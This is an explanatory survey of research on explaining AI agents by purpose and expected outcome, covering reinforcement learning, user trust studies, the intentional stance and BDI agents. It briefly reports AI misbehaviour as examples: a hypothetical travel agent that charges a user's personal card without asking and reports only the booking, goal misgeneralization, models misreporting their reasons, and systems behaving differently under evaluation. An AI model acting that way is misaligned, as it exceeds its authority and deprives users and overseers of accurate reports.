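# Explaining AI behaviour by purpose and expected outcome, and how this helps users judge alignment with their goals

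## Basic ideas of purpose, expected outcome and alignment

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods trace an output back to the inputs and computations that produced it. A smaller body of work explains an action by the goal it serves and the results the system predicts. This approach suits agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to reach an objective, such as robots, game-playing programs and language models that book travel or write software. A person who gives an agent a task can compare a stated goal or a predicted result with what they want, which is much harder to do with a computation.

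### Four explanations of one action

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a sealed packet of contracts to a lawyer who needs them by noon. The short route crosses a cobbled yard and the long one follows a paved street. The robot takes the street and arrives at ten past twelve. An explanation of the detour could take any of four forms:

- A mechanistic explanation cites the prior events, inputs or computations that produced the action. The camera detected cobbles, and the route planner therefore gave the yard a higher cost than the street.
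- A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to different behaviour. With a smooth surface in the yard, the robot would have crossed it.
- A purpose explanation, also called teleological, names the goal that the action serves. The robot took the street in order to protect the packet from jolts.
- An outcome explanation gives the results that the system predicted. By the street it expected to arrive at 12:10 without jolts, and through the yard at 11:55 with some.

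The mechanistic explanation doesn't explain what the planner's "cost" stands for, and the counterfactual one gives the lawyer little beyond a fact about the yard. The purpose explanation gives the lawyer an immediate reason to object, since jolts do not harm paper and the lawyer never asked for protection from them. The outcome explanation lets the lawyer object that 12:10 is too late, and it shows what the lawyer could have had instead. That comparison also makes it contrastive, meaning that it answers the question "why this instead of that?" Miller (2018) reviewed the social science on explanation in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that people usually want an answer to this kind of question, one that gives one or two selected causes rather than the complete list.

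These types of explanation can overlap. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose if it changes the action rather than the cause. An example is "If the robot had crossed the yard, it would have shaken the packet." Participants in their study rated purpose explanations of driving above counterfactual ones.

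Purpose also differs from expected outcome. The robot predicted that it would arrive late, but lateness was not its goal. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) borrows a test from the legal theorist Duff: an agent intends an effect if it would consider its action a failure without that effect. The robot's trip would not have been a failure if it had arrived at 11:55 without jolts, so the delay was a predicted side effect. A purpose explanation can leave out such side effects, while a list of predicted results does not show which of them the robot was pursuing.

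The usual tools of explainable AI give mechanistic explanations. Feature-attribution methods weight each input by its influence on the output, for instance by altering the inputs one at a time and recording how the output changes. Researchers first developed the best-known of these methods, LIME and SHAP, to explain classifiers (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Applied to the robot, such a method might highlight the cobbles in the camera image. From that highlight alone, a user couldn't tell whether the robot was protecting the packet, which would serve the customer, or sparing its own wheels, which would not. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) criticises earlier work on learning agents for identifying what in the environment drives an action but omitting what the agent expects the action to achieve. *Explainable Goal-Driven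 Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) treats "goal-driven" explanation as a separate research area from "data-driven" explanation. Feature weights can still be evidence about an aim. If the contents of the packet had no influence on the route, a user might well doubt that the robot was protecting them. But the user has to think of the rival aims and draw the inference unaided.

### Rewards, policies and Q-values

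Many of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent improves its choices by means of numerical rewards. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the information describing its situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the reward function is the rule that assigns the scores and so encodes the objective. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The Q-value of an action in a state is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then keeps to its policy:

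Q(state, action) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Suppose the robot's designers award 10 points for delivery and deduct 2 for a jolt, with no reward or penalty tied to noon, and set γ at 0.9. The yard takes two moves, with a jolt on the first and delivery on the second, so its Q-value is −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The street takes three moves and brings no reward before delivery, so its Q-value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A policy that picks the highest Q-value takes the street. With the same rewards but γ at 0.5, the values become 3 for the yard and 2.5 for the street, so the policy takes the yard.

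The agent does not start out with correct Q-values and has to learn them. In Q-learning, a standard method, it corrects its old estimate after each move:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 6 for the street and prefers the yard, which it estimates at 7. On a trial run it takes the first stretch of street, receives no reward, and reaches a state whose best Q-value is 9. This gives a new value for the street of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. With α at 0.5, the estimate moves halfway from 6 to 8.1, reaching 7.05, so the robot now prefers the street. The trial run improved the robot's forecast without changing its objective. A Q-value combines the objective and the forecast into one number, which ranks the options but doesn't record the future events that make up the total.

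### The alignment judgement

An alignment judgement is a user's assessment of whether a system's behaviour or objective matches their goals. A sound judgement requires comparing the user's goals, the objective the system pursues, and the results it produces. Researchers at DeepMind make a similar division, according to Analytics India Magazine. They separate the "wishes" of the people concerned, the "blueprint" used to build a system, and its actual "behaviour". However, the blueprint may not match the objective that the finished system pursues.

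The objective designers give a system can differ from the intended goals, as when the robot's objective left out the deadline. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and contrasts it with goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that looks right during training but proves wrong in use. The standard example is a video game in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, because during training reaching the end nearly always meant collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found several such cases in deep learning systems whose specification was correct. A user may therefore be wrong about an agent's goal even after reading its reward function or seeing good results in familiar settings.

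Users may also state their goals incompletely. In 100 sessions between programmers and coding agents, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that follows the instruction literally would charge customers twice. A purpose explanation ("to complete the order") would match the user's request and so would not reveal the problem, whereas a forecast of double charges would, provided the agent had made one.

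A system with the right goal can still get bad results if its forecast is wrong. Suppose the designers add the noon deadline, and the robot still takes the street because its map lacks some roadworks. The lawyer should then endorse the robot's aim but distrust its prediction. Yau and colleagues found this kind of error in a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience. The agent overestimated its risk of going over 21 and stopped drawing cards too early. The remedy depends on whether the goal or the forecast is wrong. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that better predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour, but can make matters worse if the goal is wrong, because the agent then plans more competently towards it.

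An agent's results may not match the user's goals even when its forecast is accurate. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on designing agents that people can check and correct, describes a hypothetical travel agent that reports a flight at $350, arriving at 12:30, half an hour past the user's deadline. Because the report is accurate, the user can reject the booking. In another example, the agent finds that the company's payment account has expired, charges the user's personal card without asking, and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent had the right purpose and booked a suitable flight, but the user never authorised the payment. An account of the results should therefore include the means the agent used and any side effects, so that users can compare these with their goals too.

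A user could also test the agent instead of asking for an explanation. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) looks for a "driver's test", a small set of queries that shows whether a robot's values match a person's. One version assumes that the person knows their reward function exactly, and checks the robot's actions against it. The coding sessions studied by Liu and colleagues suggest that few users could meet that condition for an ordinary task.

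### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds convincing to its recipient. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can fail to capture the computations that influenced a model's output. If the robot's planner in fact penalised wear on its wheels, "to protect your packet" would be plausible but unfaithful, while a printout of the planner's costs would be faithful but convince few customers. The main danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts such an explanation from a diagnostic system without checking it, and therefore treats the patient wrongly.

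An outcome explanation can be faithful even when the prediction it reports turns out to be wrong. "The robot expected to arrive at 11:50" is faithful if the planner computed that time, even if the robot arrived at 12:10. Checking the explanation requires some access to the prediction. For language models, researchers have only indirect measures of faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

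### Liking, trust and correct judgement

A user may like an explanation, trust the system more because of it, and still misjudge whether the system serves their goals. Liking is an opinion about the explanation, which researchers usually measure with satisfaction ratings. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on positive expectations of what another will do. A judgement about alignment is correct if it fits the facts, which only a test with a known answer can establish. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends such tests for this reason, including asking people to predict an agent's next action or to pick its goal from a list. These two tests measure different knowledge, since a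 person may correctly predict a left turn without knowing where the agent is heading.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both satisfaction and understanding. Its 189 participants had to learn the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits. One group received informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another received empty ones, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits, which only restates the aim of the exercise. A third received none. In the final test, the average error was 2.52 years with informative explanations, 3.05 with empty ones and 2.87 with none. The difference between informative and empty explanations was statistically significant, yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, which suggests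 that restating a goal users already know can satisfy them without teaching them anything.

How much users trust a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who found the system more explainable also trusted it more (correlation of 0.71), but adding explanations did not significantly change how much of its advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Eye tracking suggested that they read the explanation instead of checking the shift plan.

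That substitution can lead to overreliance, which Ibrahim and colleagues define by behaviour rather than feeling, as accepting a wrong output or delegating a decision that one should not delegate. Underreliance is the opposite failure, such as overruling a robot whose detour was sensible. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 320 people judged, with the help of AI predictions, whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a threshold. Adding neutrally worded explanations to the predictions made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance occurred in cases where the AI was wrong. The participants were judging facts rather than an agent's aims, so the findings apply to alignment judgements only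 by analogy.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who feels 80% sure of many judgements is well calibrated if about 80% of them are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) report in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations from a language model raised users' confidence even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. Explanations whose wording reflected the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the answers' accuracy.

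Researchers call trust calibrated when a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that this assumes a fixed question with a known right answer. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker's trust in the tool's distances could have been perfectly calibrated, but the hiker needed to know that the tool ranked paths by length and didn't consider shelter.

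## Why people explain actions by purpose, and whether they want this from machines

People usually explain someone's behaviour by what that person wanted and believed. If a colleague leaves a meeting early, "she wanted to catch the 5:15 train" is normally enough, without any mention of the nerve signals that moved her legs. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of why such explanations work. Some researchers infer that machines should explain themselves in the same way, while others doubt that people can learn enough about a machine from its purpose.

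### The intentional stance and everyday reasons

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" people can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, they apply the laws of physics to its physical makeup. From the design stance, they ignore the physics and rely on how the thing is supposed to function, as people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and expect it to act sensibly given those beliefs and desires.

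*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) works through Dennett's favourite example, a chess computer. The computer's "beliefs" cover the position on the board and the legal moves, and its "desire" is to win. An observer who ranks the 20 or 30 legal moves from wisest to least wise can expect the computer to pick one of the top four or so. A physicist could in principle predict the same move from the state of the circuits, but only with enormous effort. Taking the intentional stance requires no view on whether the computer is conscious. For Dennett, anything is an intentional system if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

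The psychologist Bertram Malle studied how people explain behaviour. They first sort it into intentional and unintentional. They explain a stumble by its causes, such as a loose paving stone, but they mostly explain an intentional action by the person's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires in light of which the person acted. For example, a bad mood may have helped keep someone at home on a Saturday night, but their reason was that they were saving for a house. A listener can dispute that reason by pointing out that one evening out costs very little, but can't dispute a mood in this way. Malle also observed that people expect other minds to resemble their own, and work out the rest of a person's thinking by imagining themselves in that person's position. This habit could mislead them about a machine.

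The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has argued that goals make good explanations because they are causes that hold when circumstances change. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a driver who intends to go home and still gets there by another road if the usual one is closed. Similarly, the cobbles in the delivery robot's camera image explain a single detour, but knowing that its goal is to protect the packet also lets people predict that it will avoid gravel paths and speed bumps. Such predictions depend on identifying the right goal. The game-playing agent that learned to run to the end of the level behaved in training as if its goal were to reach the coin, so anyone who explained its behaviour that way would have made wrong predictions once the coin was moved.

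People also find purposes where there are none. Children readily accept explanations by purpose for things other than behaviour, and adults under time pressure sometimes accept them even for inanimate processes. So if an explanation by purpose satisfies someone, that is weak evidence that the purpose exists.

### The case for human-style explanations from machines

Maartje de Graaf and Malle applied this psychology to robots and other artificial agents. According to Miller, they argue that people assign human-like traits to these agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Many planning programs already have parts that fit those terms. A goal can stand for a desire, a model of the environment for beliefs, and the intermediate steps of a plan for intentions.

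*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) compared how people interpret the behaviour of a human and of a humanoid robot. This study and later work by de Graaf and Malle indicate that people explain robots' behaviour by beliefs and desires. But a preference for familiar terms does not show that the terms fit the machine, or that people judge the machine more accurately after hearing them. Some researchers have tested the preference on BDI agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and Gyevnar and colleagues tested it on self-driving cars.

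### The driving study

The researchers made 14 animated traffic scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car coloured blue. In one, a building blocks the blue car's view at a corner, so the car slows, turns right and stops for two pedestrians at a crossing. In another, the blue car brakes hard when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, followed by a child.

In the first study, 54 people in the United States each watched seven scenes involving a blue car whose destination they knew. They answered four prompts about each scene in their own words. The descriptive prompt asked only what the car did. The purpose prompt asked why the car took those actions rather than others to reach its goal. The mechanistic prompt asked how the car "was influenced in the scenario" to take them. The counterfactual prompt asked what changes to the scene would make the car act differently.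 Half of the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that it was a car.

In the second study, 382 other people each watched one scene, without being told the destination, and rated 13 explanations of it. The researchers excluded the descriptions, leaving 986 explanations and 5,222 ratings. Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. These three scores agreed so closely that the researchers averaged them into one quality score. Raters also scored how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws.

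Explanations written in response to the purpose and mechanistic prompts both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones. The table gives the estimated advantage over the counterfactual prompt, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Prompt | Advantage in quality | Advantage in helping raters judge when to trust the car |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |

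The purpose prompt thus had no visible advantage over the mechanistic one. Explanations written to the same prompt could also get very different ratings. In the crossing scene, raters gave 4.8 to an explanation that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe, but 2.06 to one that it "just followed the directions". A mechanistic explanation that mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn got 4.78.

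The evidence for purpose looks stronger when based on what raters saw in the text rather than on the prompts. The best predictor of an explanation's quality score was how much it seemed to address the car's goals, desires or intentions. When the researchers removed one predictor at a time from their statistical model, removing perceived purpose worsened the fit most. The AIC, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 14,262 without perceived purpose, 14,139 without road layout and 14,108 without other road users. Perceived purpose was also associated with higher quality scores among explanations written to the other two prompts. Most explanations (73%) combined at least two types. Even among the plain descriptions, 38% contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let", although the researchers' list also included "need to" and "have to", which do not always express a purpose.

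This second result is a correlation, and the same people supplied both scores, so a rater who liked an explanation may also have been more generous about its account of the car's goals. The comparison between prompts is less open to that objection, but the counterfactual prompt did not ask for an explanation. It asked people to "describe changes to the scenario", and raters then judged the answers as explanations of the car's behaviour. The purpose prompt asked why the car took these actions over others, which is the contrastive question that Miller says people usually have in mind. Part of its advantage over the counterfactual prompt may come from that wording. Length does not explain the difference, since raters preferred longer explanations and the counterfactual ones were the longest, at about 25 words on average.

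Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. Celar and Byrne showed people the decisions of a program that judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. People were more satisfied when they read that the driver would have stayed under the limit with 3 units of alcohol than when they read that 5 units had put the driver over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people see such a program as a simple rule but a self-driving car as an agent. That is plausible, though the two lines of research also used different tasks and comparisons.

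Telling the people who wrote the explanations that the car was self-driving made no difference to the explanations' quality scores or perceived purpose. The Bayes factor was 0.02 for both measures, which favours "no difference" by about 50 to 1. Gyevnar and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply purpose to autonomous vehicles as they do to human drivers. But the rating questions called the car self-driving for everyone, so the result doesn't show that an audience wants the same explanation from a machine as from a human driver.

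For the trust question, raters judged whether the explanation let them tell when to trust the car. A high score means that they felt helped, but it does not show that they trusted the car more or in the right situations. As the table shows, the purpose prompt's effect on this score was so small that the data are compatible with no effect. Perceived purpose predicted the score better than the other features did, but this is again only a correlation.

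The study also did not measure whether the explanations were true. Onlookers wrote them after watching an animation, and nobody compared them with the calculations of a real driving system. "To keep the pedestrians safe" is a sensible explanation for why a car stops at a crossing, but its planner might stop there only because its designers penalised collisions with any object. A car designed to protect pedestrians would also stop at the crossing, but the two cars might behave differently near a plastic bag. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they collected subjective ratings, and leave open whether purpose explanations help people predict what a vehicle will do. They also point out that all the participants were American, and that preferences might differ in areas less familiar to most people than driving, such as network routing.

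The researchers released the scenes and more than 1,300 of the written explanations as a public dataset, Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions (HEADD). Because it records how people talk about driving, developers could use it to make a system's explanations sound natural. Those explanations could mislead users if the system's real objective differed from the stated one. The researchers warn that a company could describe a crash in terms of what the car "wanted", drawing attention away from the people who designed it.

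### Is a purpose enough?

When people explain their actions to one another, they rarely give more than a purpose and a few beliefs. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that machines generally need not give more either. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes this view and reduces it to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency.

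Much of the support for the first premise comes from research on human error. A lender may judge an applicant within seconds by a neat suit and later cite income as the reason. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then look for precedents to support it. Courts still accept stated reasons, and nobody expects judges to explain their decisions in terms of brain activity. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues conclude that explanations of automated decisions should also be given in terms of beliefs, desires and reasons, because technical detail would mostly get in the way. They allow a stricter standard for machines that become much more accurate and less biased than people.

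Some of their own evidence suggests caution about explanations at that level. They cite a classic experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the request included "because I have to make copies". Everyone in the queue had to make copies, so the phrase sounded like a reason but added no information. If an empty reason can persuade people, a low human standard is a poor model for machines that give explanations to millions of users.

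Their examples of suitable explanations also refer less to purpose than the theory suggests. One lists the factors, such as age and night driving, that raised or lowered a driver's predicted risk of accidents. In another, the driver learns that they would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if they had driven less at night. The factors resemble the considerations a person might cite, but neither explanation gives the purpose of the insurer's program. A driver could not tell from them whether the company wanted to price risk accurately or to discourage night-shift workers from applying.

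Zerilli adds a condition in his later paper, arguing that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to assess a decision, provided it also tracks the system's behaviour. This rules out appealing explanations that predict nothing. Alignment is still hard to judge, because two goals can predict the same behaviour in every case so far and different behaviour in the next one.

In 2022, Günther and Kasirzadeh replied to the 2019 paper with two arguments for holding machines to a higher standard. The first concerns the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software, which relied heavily on that one sensor and pushed the nose down. In the terms of the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This account omits what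 investigators most need to know, which is that a single broken part could produce the belief. The second argument is that engineers can often inspect and change the design of software, whereas nobody can redesign a judge's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that designers bear more responsibility for what software does and by default owe a fuller explanation of it.

The example also shows how little a purpose explains a failure of this kind. The software's purpose was to keep the aircraft at a safe angle, which every passenger wanted. An explanation that included its false belief would at least have directed attention to the sensor, but only the design explains why there was no protection against the error.

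Their second argument is that some systems have no beliefs that people could name. They imagine a neural network that recognises dogs from 1,200 input values, using internal features such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

No everyday belief corresponds to that expression. If attributing beliefs to the network does not help anyone predict its outputs, then the intentional stance does not apply by Dennett's own test, and a user-friendly approximation may misrepresent what the network computes. The argument is more convincing for a classifier than for an agent. A chess program built on a neural network may contain features just as strange, yet "it is trying to win" still predicts its moves well. The strange features only prevent people from checking that attribution by looking inside the program.

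Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, accept that purpose is the right level of explanation for the public but do not think that a statement of purpose suffices. Their proposal, design publicity, asks the people responsible for an algorithm to disclose four things:

- the goal of the algorithm, and for whom it is valuable
- the way they turned that goal into something a computer can measure
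- the tests they used to find out how well it achieves the goal, with the results
- proof that they apply the same algorithm consistently to everyone.

They illustrate the proposal with a stadium that scans faces at the gate to keep terrorists out. Few people would object to that goal, but suppose the vendor trained the system to maximize correct classifications. The system would treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and a security expert who learned this could object at once. There are often several ways to turn the same goal into a training target. An airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing could count as lost anyone who brought in no revenue for a year, or only those who also took no flights, which would exclude people travelling on free promotional tickets.

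The lawyer would learn from the delivery robot's disclosure that the designers wanted quick and safe delivery, deducted 2 points for each jolt, and assigned no points to the deadline. The lawyer could see the mismatch before the first packet arrived late. Test results might then show how often packets arrive on time in a town with different roads.

Unlike most of the explanations discussed so far, design publicity is meant for a public that must decide whether an algorithm is acceptable in general. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that even a justified algorithm will get some individual cases wrong. A customer who wants to know why the robot took the street today would need a separate explanation. The disclosure also describes the goal the designers intended. If training produced a different one, only the test results could reveal it, and only if the tests included situations in which the two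 goals lead to different actions.

### When attributing intentions is justified

All these proposals assume that it makes sense to attribute goals and beliefs to some machines. Critics object that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that produces statistically likely text and may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, so its words need not reflect any stable belief. On this view, explaining its behaviour by purpose is at best a convenient figure of speech.

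List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a stronger reading. He treats the success of an intentional explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of explanations that cite gravity is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett's definition, by contrast, can make agency seem to depend on the observer. In reply to the parrot objection, List draws on Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that an accurate internal map of the world would help a model predict text, so training might produce something that works like belief. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List cites a study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence of something like belief, but not yet of a goal.

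His account of control comes closer to a test for purposes. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and with it would have acted the same way in other, similar circumstances. For the delivery robot, an engineer could delete the penalty for jolts and see whether the robot now crosses the yard, then restore the penalty and see whether the robot avoids cobbles in another town. The second check turns Lombrozo's point about changing circumstances into an experiment. In a large neural network, the state to delete is hard to find, and asking the model does not solve this, because a language model can misreport its own reasons.

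*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay written in Dennett's memory, argues that researchers already use intentional vocabulary throughout their experiments on language models, and that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining how these models behave. Widespread use shows that the vocabulary is convenient, but researchers who share it could still attribute the wrong goal to a model.

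Lawyers have a further reason to care about purpose, since responsibility often depends on intent. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a way to measure how far a system behaves like an intentional actor, leaving aside whether it is conscious. The Functional Intentionality Test scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions unprompted), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan over time) and coherence. The average score places the system at one of five levels, and systems at higher levels should get closer human oversight. Designers can lower a system's level by limiting its memory, planning depth or access to tools. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it at the second-highest level, so a lawyer should have to approve its key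 clauses.

The test takes a plain average, so very different systems can reach the same level. A system that scored 4 for purpose, volition and temporal commitment, 3 for coherence and 0 for foresight would average 3.0. Chiappetta and Mahari call that level foresightful, yet the system would have no forecast to report in an outcome explanation. The purpose score measures how steadily a system pursues some objective, so a contract assistant that steadily favoured the other party could score as high as one that favoured its user. Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as a proposal that still needs validation, and warn that a system might imitate intentional behaviour during an evaluation without showing it in use.

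## Explanations drawn from an agent's explicit goals, beliefs and preferences

People usually have to guess at a machine's purpose, but programmers write the goals of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent into its code under readable names. An explanation can therefore report the goal the agent was using when it acted. Researchers have tested such explanations on people since at least 2010, mostly by asking which ones they prefer.

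### BDI agents and goal-plan trees

A BDI agent's beliefs are its stored information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the states it aims to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. In most such systems, according to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the agent uses ready-made plans rather than working out new ones. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a body. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent can adopt the plan and carry out the steps in its body. A step is either an action or a smaller goal with plans of its own.

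Goals nested in this way form a goal-plan tree. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, use the example of an agent that wants coffee at a university:

- get coffee (choose one option)
  - kitchen coffee, if a staff card is available (do every step in order)
    - get a staff card (choose one option: fetch its own, if it has one, or borrow a colleague's, if a colleague is available)
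    - go to the kitchen
    - get the coffee
  - office coffee, if Ann is in her office: go to the office, take a pod, get the coffee
  - shop coffee, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

Kitchen coffee is free but bad, office coffee is free and good, and shop coffee is the best but costs money. The actions at the ends of the branches have preconditions, which must hold before the action, and postconditions, which hold after it. For example, being at the shop is a postcondition of going there and a precondition for getting coffee there.

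### Collecting the reasons for an action

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, describes a procedure for answering the question "why did you do X?" It needs the tree, a log of the agent's actions, and a record of which conditions held. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the goals above X in the tree. Leave out any goal that only offers a choice of options, since "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".
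2. Collect the conditions that made X possible. These are the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, and the conditions attached to X and to the goals above it. Drop any precondition that an earlier action in the sequence brought about.
3. At each choice on the way down to X, collect the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
4. At each of these choices, find the options that were open but not taken, and record that the agent preferred the one it took. Such a preference is a valuing, Malle's term for a reason that expresses a liking or dislike of an action or its outcome.

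If a program tries its options in a fixed order, step 3 covers only the options that come earlier in the order, and step 4 does not apply.

Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. A colleague could have lent it a card and it had money, but Ann was out. The answer to "why did you fetch your own card?" then has six factors:

- The agent wanted kitchen coffee (step 1).
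- It had a card of its own (step 2).
- A staff card was available (step 2).
- Ann was not in her office (step 3).
- It preferred fetching its own card to borrowing a colleague's (step 4).
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee (step 4).

Someone who had given the agent money for a decent coffee would object to the last factor, but probably not to the others. Valuings help users judge alignment because they show how the agent trades one good thing against another. The delivery robot's equivalent would be "I preferred a smooth ride to an early arrival", a preference the lawyer could reject at once.

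On its own, though, a valuing gives no reason for the preference. The procedure infers the preference because the agent could have gone to the shop but didn't. The earlier version by Winikoff and colleagues can add the reason, because its designers label each option with its quality, cost and distance and rank these attributes by importance. The agent can then explain that it accepted worse coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer, and its user can reply that the cost doesn't matter. Explanations in this version can also include a later step that the action prepared for, or an option that the agent tried without success.

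Inferring a preference from an agent's choice can also be a mistake. Davies and Esfandiari point out in *Ex-Plan* that a BDI agent with several available plans may choose between them by their order or some other tie-breaking rule. If kitchen coffee came first in the program, the explanation "I preferred kitchen coffee" would be plausible but not faithful. To prevent this, designers have to mark the choice as ordered in the tree, or have the software record why it selected each plan.

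### Answering "why this instead of that?"

Winikoff's main addition is a filter for contrastive questions. Suppose the user asks, "why did you fetch your own card instead of borrowing a colleague's?" Both actions are ways of getting a staff card. Getting a card is a step towards getting coffee from the kitchen, which is one way of getting coffee. Facts about this shared part of the tree would have been just as true if the agent had borrowed a card, so they can't explain why it fetched its own.

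The filter therefore removes four of the six factors. It removes the wish for kitchen coffee because that goal lies above both actions, and the availability of a staff card because that is a condition on the same goal. It removes Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen over shop coffee because they concern the choice between three kinds of coffee, which the agent made higher up the tree. It keeps the preconditions of the action itself and whatever decided the choice at the lowest goal the two actions share, which leaves two factors: the agent had its own card, and it preferred fetching that card to borrowing a colleague's.

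The filter also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, though this example has none. Winikoff reasons that a person who asks about X presumably found nothing odd in what came before it.

How much the filter removes depends on the alternative that the user names. If the user asks "instead of going to the shop?", the two actions diverge at the top of the tree, and the same rules keep all six factors, although two of them, Ann's absence and the preference for the agent's own card, have nothing to do with the shop. If the user names no alternative, the procedure combines the answers for every valid one, which again gives all six. The short answer about the cards leaves out the preference for free coffee over good coffee. A user who asks about the wrong alternative may therefore get a clear and accurate answer that omits the preference they would have objected to.

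Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid alternative. The median contrastive answer stopped growing once full answers had more than about 10 factors. In large programs, people may therefore read an explanation only if it has been filtered.

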